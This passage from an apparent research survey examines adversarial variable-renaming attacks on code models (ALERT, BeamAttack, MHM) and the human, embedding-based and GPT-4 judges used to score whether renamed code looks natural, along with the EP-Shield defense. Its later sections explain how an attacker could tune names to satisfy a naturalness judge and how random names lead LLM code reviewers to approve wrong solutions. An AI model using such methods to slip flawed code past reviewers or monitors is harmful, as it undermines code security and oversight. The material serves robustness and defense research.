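The altered programs came from Defects4J, a collection of 835 bugs from 17 open-source Java projects. Le-Cong and colleagues kept the 220 bugs that had a fix in one place and a suitable method to alter. They applied 18 kinds of change to code at the location of the bug. Two kinds rename a variable, either to its first letter (`data` becomes `d`) or to a name suggested by CodeBERT (`list` becomes `arr`). The other 16 rewrite expressions or whole statements, such as changing `i++` to `i = i + 1` or a `for` loop to a `while` loop.

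Ten developers judged the changes, with five assigned to each. Four of the ten had one year of experience, and the most experienced had seven. The developers saw the original and altered methods with the difference marked, and could consult the file and the project. They rated two statements about each change, that it reduced readability and that it broke conventions, on a scale from "disagree" to "agree" with no middle option. Le-Cong and colleagues counted any developer who agreed with either statement, even weakly, as finding the change unnatural.

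Judges took about 15 seconds on average to assess a renaming and 18 seconds to assess a change to a statement. Le-Cong and colleagues interpret the extra time on harder cases as a sign that people did not answer arbitrarily. Fifteen seconds is enough to form an impression of a new name but far too little to work out what an unfamiliar method does, which took the developers in Avidan and Feitelson's experiment several minutes. The survey can therefore identify names that look wrong, but it would miss many misleading names that look right.

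### Which changes passed

Le-Cong and colleagues call a change natural or unnatural if at least four of its five judges agreed, and disputed otherwise. The table shows the results by kind of change, with some values calculated from the published totals.

| Kind of change | Number | Natural | Unnatural | Disputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renaming | 854 | 61.0% | 15.9% | 23.1% |
| Rewriting an expression | 140 | 67% | 7% | 26% |
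| Rewriting a statement | 104 | 25% | 65% | 10% |
| All | 1,098 | 58.4% | 19.5% | 22.1% |

The first version of the study covered 1,178 changes to 225 bugs. The tables changed in the revised version, but its text still contains some of the old figures, including 58.8% natural and 19.3% unnatural.

Developers judged renamings natural much more often than changes to statements, which often rearrange code in ways that make it harder to follow. But the 61% that Le-Cong and colleagues report for renaming combines two very different methods, one using first letters and the other using CodeBERT's suggestions, so it does not show how often CodeBERT finds a natural name. The ratings of ALERT's names don't show this either, because ALERT filters CodeBERT's suggestions before using them.

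CodeBERT produced some bad names in the survey. In a method that computes the greatest common divisor of two numbers, `u` and `v`, it replaced `v` with `V`. The change hardly affects the meaning, but it breaks the same Java convention as BeamAttack's `Cooks`. In another method, a renaming changed the parameter `val1` to `L` but left the matching parameter `val2` unchanged.

The two methods could rename something in 209 of the buggy programs, and the judges accepted at least one renaming in 192 of those. Requiring naturalness therefore excludes many individual names but rarely leaves a program with no acceptable renaming.

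### How far the judges agreed

The published counts show how many of the five judges considered each change natural:

| Judges who considered it natural | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of changes | 320 | 321 | 16 | 227 | 172 | 42 |

The five judges unanimously rejected only 42 changes, about 4%. Of the 243 disputed changes, 227 had three votes against and two in favor. By simple majority, 441 changes would count as unnatural, or 40% rather than 19.5%. For renamings alone, the share would rise from 15.9% to between 37% and 39%, so how natural they appear depends heavily on how the disputed cases are counted.

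Surprisingly few changes had exactly three votes in favor, given how many had two or four. Three strict judges who often assessed the same changes could have caused this.

Le-Cong and colleagues summarize the agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which compares how often judges agree with how often they would agree by chance:

```
κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)
```

P is the share of agreeing pairs among all pairs of judges who assessed the same change. From the counts above, it is 0.688. Pₑ is the share expected if the judges had given the same overall number of "natural" and "unnatural" verdicts but distributed them at random. About 64.8% of verdicts were "natural", so Pₑ is 0.648² + 0.352², or 0.544. This gives

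```
κ = (0.688 − 0.544) / (1 − 0.544) ≈ 0.32
```

As with Krippendorff's alpha, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. By a common convention, 0.32 counts as "fair" agreement. Two judges agreed on more than two thirds of the changes, but they would have agreed on more than half by chance.

Low agreement is common when developers judge code quality. In *Automated Extract Method Refactoring with Open-Source LLMs* (2025), nine developers rated original and restructured code for qualities such as readability, and the average kappa between pairs of raters was about 0.30. The study used a different form of kappa, which gives partial credit for close ratings, so the comparison is rough. People agree more on questions with firmer answers. When two of the researchers in the Le-Cong study independently checked whether patches really fixed the bugs, their kappa was 0.919.

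A constraint that matched one developer's opinion perfectly would therefore still not match many others'. An attacker may have to satisfy only one reviewer, whose tolerance for odd names is hard to predict from an average.

### Seven repair tools

Le-Cong and colleagues gave each repair tool the exact location of the bug, so that a failure to find it would not affect the results. Each tool then generated a list of patches. A patch was "plausible" if it passed all the project's tests, and "correct" if both researchers who checked it also judged that it fixed the bug. An altered program counted as changing the outcome if the result moved between wrong, plausible and correct, in either direction.

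Across the seven tools, 24.6% of changed outcomes came from unnatural changes, 52.4% from natural ones and the rest from disputed ones. Le-Cong and colleagues call the 24.6% a false alarm rate. The term fits if the aim is to predict how a tool performs on ordinary code, but it assumes that code people dislike is also rare. The study didn't ask the judges how often they would expect to see such code, and bad names such as `targetSting` do get into respected projects.

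Unnatural changes made up 19.5% of the sample and were about 1.4 times as likely as natural ones to alter the outcome. This does not prove that tools struggle with code because it looks unnatural. Nearly a third of the unnatural changes rewrote statements, compared with 4% of the natural ones, and a rewritten statement may be harder to repair for reasons unrelated to how natural it looks.

The next table shows how often each tool found a correct fix. If a bug had several altered versions, the tool's score for that bug was the fraction it fixed, such as 0.6 for three out of five.

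| Tool | Correct, original code | Correct, natural changes | Reported drop, natural changes | Reported drop, all changes | Bugs with an outcome altered by natural renaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaRepair | 13.7% | 12.3% | 11.8% | 17.9% | 13.0% |
| Recoder | 15.7% | 14.7% | 6.5% | 14.0% | 10.4% |
| SequenceR | 9.8% | 7.6% | 29.7% | 31.4% | 7.3% |
| SelfAPR | 14.7% | 12.0% | 22.5% | 25.5% | 17.2% |
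| RewardRepair | 19.6% | 15.2% | 28.6% | 35.6% | 18.8% |
| Incoder | 16.2% | 15.9% | 1.5% | 9.0% | 15.1% |
| RepairLLama | 33.3% | 27.1% | 23.1% | 23.2% | 22.4% |

The reported relative drops look too large. RepairLLama's rate fell from 33.3% to 27.1%, a relative drop of 18.6%, which matches the figure in another table in the study. The reported 23.1% is consistent with dividing by the lower rate instead of the original one. Both columns of drops seem to use this method, so they are still useful for comparing natural changes with all changes.

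Most of the drop disappeared for Recoder and Incoder when only natural changes counted, but almost none of it did for RepairLLama and SequenceR. Averaged over the seven tools, the reported drop shrank from 22.4% to 17.7%. Unnatural code had exaggerated the tools' weakness, but most of that weakness was real by the judges' standard. These results call for some caution because the samples are small, and Recoder's drop amounts to about two bugs out of the 204 in the natural test.

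Which repair tool looks better can also depend on whether the code has been changed. RewardRepair fixed more of the original bugs than Incoder (19.6% against 16.2%), but slightly fewer after natural changes (15.2% against 15.9%). Most of the patches Incoder lost had passed the tests without being correct, so its rate of correct fixes barely fell.

Natural renamings alone changed the outcome for 7.3% to 22.4% of the 192 bugs that had such renamings, depending on the repair tool. SequenceR's low figure is weak evidence of robustness, because it fixed only about 20 bugs to begin with and so had few fixes to lose. Some outcomes improved. For example, Incoder could not fix one bug when a variable was named `ctxt`, but fixed it when the variable was renamed `context`. Across all kinds of natural changes, RepairLLama did worse on at least one version of 35 bugs and better on at least one version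 of 27.

Memorization may account for part of the losses. Defects4J has been public for years, and a language model may have seen both the bugs and their fixes during training. Any rewrite, even a natural one, makes it harder to recall a fix word for word. Le-Cong and colleagues treat this as another weakness, but it means the same renaming might cause smaller losses on code the model has never seen.

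### Fixed changes and deliberate attacks

In the repair test, Le-Cong and colleagues applied the same 18 kinds of change to every program and recorded the results, whereas an attack searches for names that make a model fail. The judges accepted 521 renamings for 192 bugs, fewer than three per bug. An attack like ALERT can try far more.

The test can show that ordinary-looking names alter a model's output even when nobody chose them to do so. An attacker who could try the same names would find all those failures and probably others. The 7.3% to 22.4% figures are not an attack success rate, because they include improvements and cover bugs that the tool didn't fix even with the original names.

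The survey is a less reliable guide to how natural an attack's names would look. Its 61% figure describes names that the two methods produced before anyone had tested them on a model. An attack keeps only the names that cause a failure, and these may be stranger than average, because unnatural changes altered outcomes more often. But an attacker with several working versions can choose the most natural one, which would make the names look less strange. To find out which effect is larger, researchers would have to show developers the names that an attack had selected.

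### Measuring the change in cross-entropy

Judging the 1,178 changes in the first version of the study took about 60 working hours and cost around 800 US dollars. Le-Cong and colleagues therefore looked for an automatic score. They first tried cross-entropy, assuming that unnatural code would be harder for a language model to predict. But the naturally altered programs had higher cross-entropy than the unnaturally altered ones.

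This is because a small edit barely affects the average for a whole method. A method full of unusual calculations has high cross-entropy before and after a renaming, and a very ordinary method has low cross-entropy both times. The correlation between the scores of the original and altered code was 0.96 to 0.99, depending on the language model. Plain cross-entropy therefore depends mostly on the method and only slightly on the alteration.

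To correct for this, Le-Cong and colleagues compare the two scores. They call the result Relative Naturalness Changes, or RNC:

```
RNC = ( H(b') − H(b) ) / H(b)
```

Here b is the original buggy code, b' is the altered code, and H is cross-entropy. In an invented example, one renaming raises a simple method's cross-entropy from 1.00 to 1.20, and another raises a complicated method's from 3.00 to 3.03. Measured by plain cross-entropy, the second altered method is far less natural than the first. But RNC is 0.20 for the first renaming and 0.01 for the second, which shows that the first was the larger disturbance. A negative RNC means the change made the code more predictable.

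The study tests both scores by their AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen unnatural change as less natural than a randomly chosen natural one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a score that always ranks the pair correctly gives 1.

| Language model | Plain cross-entropy | RNC |
|---|---|---|
| Simple model using the previous three tokens | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| GPT-Neo | 0.40 | 0.59 |
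| BLOOM | 0.42 | 0.66 |
| Code Llama | 0.40 | 0.70 |

RNC did best with Code Llama, the only one of the three large models trained specifically for code. Even so, its AUC of 0.70 means RNC ranks about three pairs in ten in the wrong order. That may be good enough to filter a large collection of altered programs, but a project could not rely on it to accept or reject a single name.

The result is also weaker evidence about renaming than it seems, because the test mixed all 18 kinds of change. A score based only on the kind of change, marking every rewritten statement as unnatural and everything else as natural, would reach an AUC of about 0.64 on the changes where at least four judges agreed, since the judges disliked most rewritten statements. Part of RNC's success could therefore come from detecting large changes. An AUC for the 854 renamings alone would show whether it can distinguish good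 names from bad ones.

RNC did not differ significantly between disputed changes that leaned natural and those that leaned unnatural. Le-Cong and colleagues interpret this as a sign that such cases are hard for both people and models. But one group had only 16 changes, so the comparison had little chance of detecting a difference.

They also tested the score on training data by adding renamed programs to the data for RepairLLama and measuring how often the model reproduced the developers' fix exactly. When they added the 20% of renamings that were most natural by RNC, the exact-match rate on unaltered code rose from 73.0% to 80.3%. When they added all the renamings, it fell to 61.0%. The less natural names may have caused the drop, but the larger sets also contained more copies of the same bugs, which Le-Cong and colleagues suspect led the model to overfit. Adding a random 20% of the renamings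 would have helped separate the two explanations.

### Later tests

Three of the researchers soon used RNC in place of human judges. In *Can LLMs Reason About Program Semantics?*, Le-Cong, Le and Murray (2025) asked language models to write formal specifications for Java programs, stating precisely what each method requires and guarantees. A separate tool then checked each specification against the code. The researchers altered 700 programs with 18 kinds of change, ranked the results by RNC, kept the more natural half, and tested three models on 1,794 of the altered programs.

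When a model had written a valid specification for the original program, it failed on 27.2% (DeepSeek-V3), 29.2% (GPT-4o) or 39.2% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) of the altered versions. The models' overall success rates fell much less, for example from 11.9% to 10.9% for GPT-4o. Losing 29.2% of its successes would alone have lowered GPT-4o's rate to about 8.4%, so it must also have succeeded on some altered programs after failing on the originals.

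Some of this movement may not come from the changes. The researchers ran the models at a setting that makes their answers vary between attempts, and a model that succeeds on one program in ten may well fail when it tries the same program again. Running the unaltered programs twice would have shown how much of the movement was due to this variation. "Natural" also has a weaker meaning here than in the survey, because keeping the better half of a collection guarantees only that it scored higher than the other half.

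Repair tools built on newer language models also lose fixes when code is rewritten. *DynaFix* (2025) compares the tool it introduces, also called DynaFix, with a competitor, ReinFix, on 467 pairs of original and rewritten bugs. After the rewrite, DynaFix lost 37.22% of its correct repairs and ReinFix lost 54.43%. These losses look worse than the drops in the Le-Cong study partly because they leave out bugs that a tool could fix only after the rewrite. *HEJ-Robust* (Yang, 2026) provides another test set, with eight kinds of behavior-preserving change to short Java programs.

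A model that does well on the original code can do worse when the code is rewritten. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026), GPT-5.2 predicted the results of short programs with 99.24% accuracy, but only about 76.4% after the researchers renamed variables. Other rewrites lowered its accuracy by the same amount. Gemini 3 Pro did as well as GPT-5.2 on the original programs and lost less accuracy on the altered ones.

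*BloomAPR* (2025) deliberately varies the kind of name, testing repair tools on two versions of the same bug. The first uses meaningless strings of letters and digits as names, and the second uses alternative names that suit the context. If a tool fails only on the first, it probably needs names as clues. If it also fails on the second, even reasonable names can disrupt its repairs.

*Consistent or Sensitive?* (2026) tests tools that revise code after a review. It uses random five-letter names and also shuffles the existing names among a method's variables. Shuffled names can meet both criteria from the interviews, readability and consistency with the project's conventions, even though they belong to the wrong variables.

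## Automatic naturalness scores checked against people

Even with the best language model, Relative Naturalness Changes ranked about three in ten pairs of natural and unnatural changes in the wrong order. Most researchers who design renaming attacks use a simpler score, the cosine between two names' vectors, and rarely test it against programmers' opinions. Other researchers have run such tests on pairs of names and on whole programs altered by an attack.

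### Related names and interchangeable names

In *IdBench*, Wainakh, Rauf and Pradel (2019) surveyed 500 developers about names from JavaScript code. About half volunteered, and the others earned one dollar each through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Most had at least five years of experience.

Each developer saw 18 pairs of names without any code and rated, on five-point scales, how related the names were and whether one could substitute for the other. Each also saw 15 short pieces of code with a blank in place of a name and chose which of two names fit better. If developers chose the two names about equally often, the pair counted as similar in context.

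Because two names picked at random are usually unrelated, Wainakh and colleagues used two existing embeddings to find pairs at different levels of similarity, then added some hand-picked synonyms and some random pairs. They discarded ratings that disagreed strongly with the rest, which left 291 pairs in the largest version of the benchmark and 167 in the strictest. The table shows some of the developers' ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

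| Pair | Related | Similar | Similar in context |
|---|---|---|---|
| `reset`, `clear` | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| `count`, `total` | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| `rows`, `columns` | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| `setMinutes`, `setSeconds` | 0.91 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| `setInterval`, `clearInterval` | 0.86 | 0.09 | 0.34 |

Developers considered all five pairs closely related but only the first two interchangeable. A constraint meant to preserve a name's meaning needs to test whether names are interchangeable.

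Wainakh and colleagues compared the ratings with seven automatic scores, using Spearman's rank correlation. This correlation is 1 if a score puts the pairs in the same order as people do, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. In *VarCLR*, Chen, Lacomis and colleagues (2021) later reran three of the seven scores with updated scripts and published exact values. The ranges below cover the three versions of the benchmark.

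| Score | Correlation with relatedness | Correlation with similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Edit distance | 0.47–0.48 | 0.30–0.32 |
| FastText, predicting the surroundings from the name | 0.68–0.71 | 0.28–0.30 |
| FastText, predicting the name from its surroundings | 0.72–0.74 | 0.35–0.38 |

The other learned embeddings were two versions of word2vec and one that uses paths through a program's syntax tree. All three scored below FastText on relatedness, with the lowest at 0.41, and none scored above the better FastText version on similarity. The best correlation in the fill-in-the-blank test was 0.36.

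If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.38 means that FastText's scores match people's ratings on which of two pairs is more similar about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For relatedness, a correlation of 0.74 corresponds to about 77%.

Wainakh and colleagues treat the raters' agreement with each other, 0.62 for similarity in the strictest version, as an upper limit for any score. The limit is loose, and FastText exceeded the corresponding one for relatedness, 0.67, because an average of ten or more ratings is steadier than one person's opinion. Discarding dissenting raters also inflated the measured agreement. Still, 0.38 leaves a lot of room for improvement.

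### Why opposites get similar vectors

Word2vec gives `minimum` and `maximum` similar vectors, as it does `add` and `remove`, because the names in each pair appear in similar code. FastText also uses short runs of letters, so names with similar spellings tend to get similar vectors. Of the nine three-letter runs in `setInterval`, six also occur in `clearInterval`, although the first function starts a repeating timer and the second stops it. Plain edit distance has the same weakness, since changing `minimum` to either `maximum` or `minimal` takes two letter substitutions.

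The five names closest to `minText` in FastText were, in order, `maxText`, `minLengthText`, `microsecText`, `maxLengthText` and `minuteText`. ACCENT uses word2vec and different training data, so its list would differ. But if a rule like ACCENT's, which allows the five nearest names, were applied to this list, it would allow the opposite name, `maxText`, and no good synonym. The length limit in RNNS would not exclude `maxText`, which is as long as `minText`.

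For `count`, the five nearest names were `countTbl`, `countInt`, `countRTO`, `countsAsNum` and `countOne`. None replaces `count` as well as `total`, which FastText ranked lower because it shares few letters with `count`. The constraint can therefore make an attack's names stranger by excluding ordinary synonyms. Abbreviations were also a problem. For pairs such as `cfg` and `conf`, more than half of the correlations Wainakh and colleagues measured were negative, though each subset had only 7 to 22 pairs.

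CODA and Strike both rank names with FastText, so these results apply directly to them. The correlations may even overstate how well the ranking works inside an attack, because IdBench includes obviously unrelated pairs, such as `re` and `destruct`, that are easy to rank last. An attack chooses among the top-ranked names, where synonyms, opposites and near-copies are mixed together.

Every name in IdBench occurred more than 50 times in real code, so the benchmark cannot show how an embedding would score an invented name like `swapBlace`.

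### Learning from names that programmers replaced

Chen and colleagues tried to train a model to distinguish interchangeable names from merely related ones. They searched the histories of 568 C# projects for small edits in which a programmer had renamed a variable, and collected 66,855 pairs of old and new names. A programmer might well change `avg` to `mean`, but would rarely change `min` to `max` without also changing the code.

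Their method, VarCLR, trains a model to place the two names in each pair close together and everything else further away. For an old name u and its replacement v, the training error is

```
loss = −ln [ exp(cos(u, v)/τ) / Σ exp(cos(u, w)/τ) ]
```

The sum covers v and the replacement names from the other pairs in the same training batch. The constant τ is 0.05, which magnifies small differences. Suppose the batch contains only one other replacement name. If u has a cosine of 0.9 with v and 0.8 with the other name, the fraction is about 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If both cosines are 0.9, the fraction is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Training reduces the loss by moving the wrong name away from u.

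The strongest version of VarCLR starts from CodeBERT and reached a correlation of 0.51 to 0.53 with developers' similarity ratings. A much simpler version, which averages the vectors of a name's parts, reached 0.44 to 0.47, so much of the gain over FastText came from the training pairs rather than from a more powerful network. The strongest version's correlation with relatedness was higher, at 0.79 to 0.80, so it still tracks association better than interchangeability.

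Its nearest names to `minText` were `minLengthText`, `minContent` and `maxText`, in that order. The opposite name, `maxText`, dropped from first place to third, but a list of the nearest five or 30 names would still include it.

Such a list would also leave out many good names. Chen and colleagues took 100 pairs that developers had rated fairly similar and searched for each name's partner among 208,434 candidates. The partner was among the 100 nearest names in 47% of cases with VarCLR and 37% with FastText. A list of 30 would therefore miss more than half of the partners with either method.

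VarCLR would also be a poor filter for misspellings, and could let names like `foundait` through a naturalness constraint. Some of the edits in its training data correct typing errors, so the model learns to treat a misspelled name as similar to its correct form. Chen and colleagues consider this an advantage and tested VarCLR as a spelling corrector.

CodeBERT without the extra training had a correlation of only 0.13 with the similarity ratings. This matters for ALERT, which uses CodeBERT's vectors to choose its final candidates, but it does not test ALERT directly. Chen and colleagues gave CodeBERT isolated names, whereas CodeBERT was trained on whole programs and ALERT gives it the surrounding code.

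### A cosine has no fixed meaning

Even a score that ranks names well needs a sensible cut-off. Asjad (2026), in *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code*, measured typical cosine similarities for names from 45 short C functions, using the general-purpose text model all-MiniLM-L6-v2. On this measure, where identical names would score 1, pairs of unrelated names averaged about 0.31 and names paired with acceptable synonyms averaged about 0.43.

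The average scores for arbitrary names and acceptable synonyms differ by only 0.12, on a scale where most people would probably read 0.43 as a poor match. RNNS requires a cosine above 0.85 in its own embedding, but in the model used here, that cut-off would reject many names that a programmer would accept. Asjad wrote the synonyms by hand, and in one of the two sets of functions they covered only 47% of the names, so the averages are approximate.

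The baseline also depends on where the names come from. When Asjad compared names written by a language model with unrelated original names, the average similarity was only 0.24 to 0.26. Language models tend to write long compound names, and the originals were short. An attack that generates names and one that borrows them from existing code could therefore get different similarity scores even if their names were equally suitable.

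### GPT-4's scores for four attacks

Mu scored naturalness with a language model instead of cosine similarity. The study attacked CodeBERT, CodeGPT and PLBART on clone detection, vulnerability detection and summarization, using ALERT, BeamAttack, MHM and WIR. WIR finds the identifiers that matter most to the victim model and replaces them at random. GPT-4 then scored more than 50,000 successful adversarial examples from 1 to 5.

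The prompt showed GPT-4 the original program beside the altered one and identified the altered one as adversarial. A single score covered both whether the new names suited their role in the program and whether an experienced programmer might plausibly use them.

| Attack | GPT-4's overall average | Range of averages by task and victim model |
|---|---|---|
| BeamAttack | 2.33 | 1.80–2.62 |
| ALERT | 1.94 | 1.40–2.17 |
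| WIR | 1.18 | 1.07–1.29 |
| MHM | 1.16 | 1.03–1.28 |

The two attacks that use context-aware substitution scored higher than the two that substitute names at random, which matches what human raters found for ALERT and MHM. But GPT-4 rated most of the output of all four attacks as unnatural. Mu writes that no attack averaged above 2, but BeamAttack averaged above 2 overall, and ALERT did so on summarization.

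ALERT and BeamAttack both produced their most natural examples on summarization, probably because the attack only has to push the BLEU score to zero, which a mild renaming can do. In attacks on PLBART's summaries, a quarter of BeamAttack's examples scored 4 or 5. On vulnerability detection, where someone might have a real reason to get past a reviewer, only 2% to 4% of ALERT's examples scored that high.

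### GPT-4 and six people

Six practitioners with at least three years of programming experience scored adversarial examples too. Mu describes the examples as half of the full collection, or about 25,000. Even with one rater per example, each person would have had to judge more than 4,000 programs. The study does not report how many people rated each example or how closely the six agreed.

| Attack | GPT-4 and people gave the same score | Scores within one point |
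|---|---|---|
| MHM | 86% | 100% |
| WIR | 82% | 100% |
| BeamAttack | 57% | 97% |
| ALERT | 49% | 90% |

Agreement between GPT-4 and the six practitioners was highest on MHM's examples, which were also the easiest to agree on. GPT-4 gave between 75% and 97% of them a score of 1, depending on the task and victim model. Someone who gave every MHM example a 1 without reading it would have matched GPT-4 about as often as the practitioners did.

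The column for scores within one point is even less informative. GPT-4 rarely gave ALERT's examples more than a 3, so a person who always answered 2 would have come within one point of GPT-4 on 88% to 99% of them. The exact agreement of 49% is more informative and suggests that GPT-4 can recognize absurd names but is much less reliable on plausible ones, where an automatic score would be most useful.

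Mu also compared the sets of scores with a Mann-Whitney test and took a p-value below 0.05 as proof of consistency. But a small p-value on this test is evidence that one set of scores tends to be higher than the other. If Mu reported the result correctly, people and GPT-4 differed systematically, and the paper does not show which was stricter. A large p-value would not have proved agreement either, because two judges can have the same average and disagree on every program.

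### Why ALERT averaged almost 4 in one study and almost 2 in another

The four programmers in the original ALERT study gave ALERT's names an average score of 3.95, the raters in the CODA study gave them about 4.50, and GPT-4 gave them 1.94. Given the agreement figures, GPT-4's lower average is unlikely to be due only to it being harsher than people.

People and GPT-4 gave the same score to 49% of ALERT's examples and differed by one point on another 41%. Suppose that every disagreement was in ALERT's favor, and that people scored the remaining 10% a full four points higher, the most the scale allows. If these examples were typical of the full collection, the human average would be

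```
1.94 + 0.41 × 1 + 0.10 × 4 = 2.75
```

Even in the most favorable case, Mu's six practitioners rated ALERT's code more than a point lower than the four programmers in the ALERT study did, so most of the disagreement is between the two groups of human raters.

The scoring system could give ordinary code good scores. Mu trained a smaller model to imitate GPT-4's scores and applied it to 3,000 unaltered programs. Judging from the published false alarm rates, their average score was about 4.1 to 4.3, depending on the task. The model scored each program without a second version beside it, which probably raised the scores.

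The choice of code may explain part of the difference. The ALERT study used only short C functions on which all three of its attacks had succeeded, a selection that probably favored mild changes. Mu scored all successful examples on different datasets, and the published ones are in Java.

The instructions also differed. ALERT's raters scored highlighted variable names without knowing which attack had produced them. Mu's prompt labeled the altered program adversarial, which could encourage a judge to look for faults, and required one score for the whole program. If an attack produces three good names and one absurd one, a person's ratings of the individual names might average 4, while a judge scoring the whole program might give it a 2.

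ALERT's raters may have been more generous because they also saw MHM's random names, whereas GPT-4 scored each example separately. If the practitioners saw GPT-4's written analyses, they may also have had a reason to score low. Mu told them to ignore the length of "the answers", which suggests, but does not establish, that they saw the analyses.

An experimenter could separate these causes by giving the original ALERT examples to new raters and to a language model, using both sets of instructions. Until someone does, neither 3.95 nor 1.94 is a dependable measure of how natural ALERT's names are. Both studies rated ALERT well above MHM, so that ranking is better supported.

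### Common measures compared with human ratings

Mu also tested seven widely used measures against the practitioners' scores. The last column gives the average of Spearman's correlation and two other correlation coefficients, as in Mu. Measures of change should have negative values, because more change should mean less natural code.

| Measure | Spearman's correlation | Average of three coefficients |
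|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| CodeBLEU | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Identifier change rate | −0.19 | −0.21 |
| Token change rate | −0.31 | −0.30 |
| Average edit distance | −0.47 | −0.44 |
| Average code similarity | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| CodeBERTScore | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Mu's trained judge | 0.67 | 0.68 |

Perplexity is another way to express cross-entropy, so it ranks programs in the same order. Its near-zero correlation fits Le-Cong and colleagues' finding that renaming barely changes a whole program's score. CodeBLEU fails because it gives credit for matching syntax and data flow, which renaming leaves unchanged.

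CodeBERTScore compares the embedding vectors of individual tokens in two programs. Ignoring sign, its correlation with people's judgments was no stronger than that of edit distance, which counts changed characters. This is disappointing for an embedding-based score, since edit distance does not take meaning into account.

The trained judge did best, but unlike the other measures, it had learned from GPT-4's scores for the same four attacks. The correlations also combine all the attacks, so a judge can get a fairly high correlation just by telling MHM's code from BeamAttack's, even if it cannot tell BeamAttack's better names from its worse ones. A separate correlation for each attack would show whether the judge can also tell better names from worse ones within an attack.

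### Repairing names and flagging clean code

Mu's trained judge is part of EP-Shield, a defense built on Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model with 7 billion parameters. EP-Shield first scores a program. If the score is low, it looks for names that an attacker may have changed and replaces them with more natural ones. The new names only need to lead the victim model back to its earlier answer, so they don't have to match the originals.

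In one example, an attack renamed a Java method from `float4` to `f256` and its parameter `d` to `j`. The method builds a floating-point number from four bytes, but the victim model's summary mentioned "the F256 value of two bits". EP-Shield renamed the method `calculateFloat` and the parameters `byte1` to `byte4`. The new summary, "Calculate a float from four bytes", was better than the one for the original code.

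The table shows how often CodeBERT returned to a correct answer after three defenses. Adversarial fine-tuning trains the victim model further on altered programs paired with their correct answers.

| Task | Adversarial fine-tuning | Repair by GPT-4 | Repair by EP-Shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone detection | 89.3% | 96.7% | 98.8% |
| Vulnerability detection | 92.2% | 98.2% | 95.9% |
| Summarization | 74.7% | 92.0% | 91.1% |

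EP-Shield's advantage over fine-tuning varied widely across the other victim models. For CodeGPT on clone detection, EP-Shield repaired 98.2% of the examples, compared with 20.8% for fine-tuning. For PLBART on vulnerability detection, the two methods were nearly equal, at 87.2% and 87.5%.

EP-Shield also repaired 87% to 99.5% of vulnerability examples from RNNS, an attack it wasn't trained on. It did worse on authorship attribution, repairing 69% to 77% of examples. Variable names are evidence of who wrote a program, and replacing an attacker's names with generic good ones doesn't restore that evidence.

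These repair rates do not prove that naturalness restores the right answer. An attack searches for particular names that mislead one model, so almost any other names might break the effect. Even before its special training, Qwen repaired 64% to 81% of clone-detection examples. A useful control would have replaced the suspicious names with other random ones, or with `v1`, `v2` and so on.

False alarms are a more practical problem. If EP-Shield flags every program with a score of 2 or less, it wrongly flags 3.9% of clean programs in vulnerability detection, 6.1% in clone detection and 9.5% in summarization. Raising the threshold to 3 increases the false alarm rate to between 7% and 17%. At a threshold of 4, EP-Shield flags more than 60% of clean programs.

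Suppose one program in 1,000 contains an attack, and the judge flags 80% of attacks and 5% of clean programs. Among 100,000 programs, it would flag 80 of the 100 attacks and 4,995 clean programs, so fewer than 2% of the flagged programs would contain an attack. That is probably too many false alarms for a security team that has to investigate each one. It might be acceptable to someone who only renames the variables in flagged programs, provided the renaming does not spoil correct answers on clean code, which Mu did not test.

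Mu's finding that over 80% of ALERT's examples are detectable also needs careful interpretation, because GPT-4 gave those low scores with the original program beside the altered one. A defender normally receives only one program. Mu adjusted the prompt for that case and measured false alarms, but did not report how many attacks GPT-4 would catch without the original.

### Choosing names to satisfy the judge

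An attacker can also use a judge. Mu suggests adding its naturalness score as a constraint on renaming attacks, so that the search rejects names the judge scores as unnatural. EP-Shield was designed to need little compute, and an attacker who trained a similar model could query it as often as needed.

Mu estimates that using GPT-4 at every step of an ALERT attack would cost about 18 dollars per example, because the attack queries its victim more than 2,000 times. But the attacker could first find several versions that fool the victim and ask GPT-4 to score only those. At the same price, scoring ten versions would cost well under a dollar. Some existing examples would need no further work, such as the quarter of BeamAttack's examples against PLBART's summaries that already scored 4 or 5.

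An attacker who searches for names that the judge scores highly would find some good names and others that exploit the judge's mistakes. The more candidates the attacker tries, the more of those mistakes the search will find. Mu tested EP-Shield on unfamiliar attacks, but none of them was designed to obtain a high score, so the results do not show how well the defense would work against an attacker who knew about it.

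Other research shows that names can sway language-model judges in unexpected directions. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, asked models whether solutions to programming problems were correct, then replaced the variable names with random strings. One might expect the code to look worse. Instead, the judges approved more of the wrong solutions:

| Judge and language | Wrong solutions approved, original names | Wrong solutions approved, random names |
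|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Python | 36.9% | 44.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Python | 36.5% | 48.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, C++ | 20.7% | 33.3% |

The effect grew with the length of the random names. Moon and colleagues suggest that a judge may associate unusual names with sophistication. The models are older, and judging correctness is a different task from judging naturalness. Still, when a project uses a language model to review code, names that a naturalness judge would reject could help a faulty program pass a correctness check.

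*Bias in the Loop* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that language-model judges of code can approximate people's preferences on average, but that their decisions depend on the model, the task format and the wording of the prompt. An attacker who doesn't know which judge a project uses would therefore find it somewhat hard to prepare for. This sensitivity also makes it hard to compare naturalness scores from different studies.

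### Names that people prefer but misread

A naturalness score could match people's preferences perfectly and still be high for names that mislead them. Yang, Grandel and colleagues (2025) demonstrated the difference between preferred and reliable names in *A Human Study of Automatically Generated Decompiler Annotations*. A decompiler reconstructs source code from a compiled program, but the original variable names are usually gone. The 40 participants, mostly students and all with some experience of decompilation, answered questions about four reconstructed functions. Some versions had generic names such as `a1` and `a2`, and others had names and types suggested by a machine-learning tool called DIRTY.

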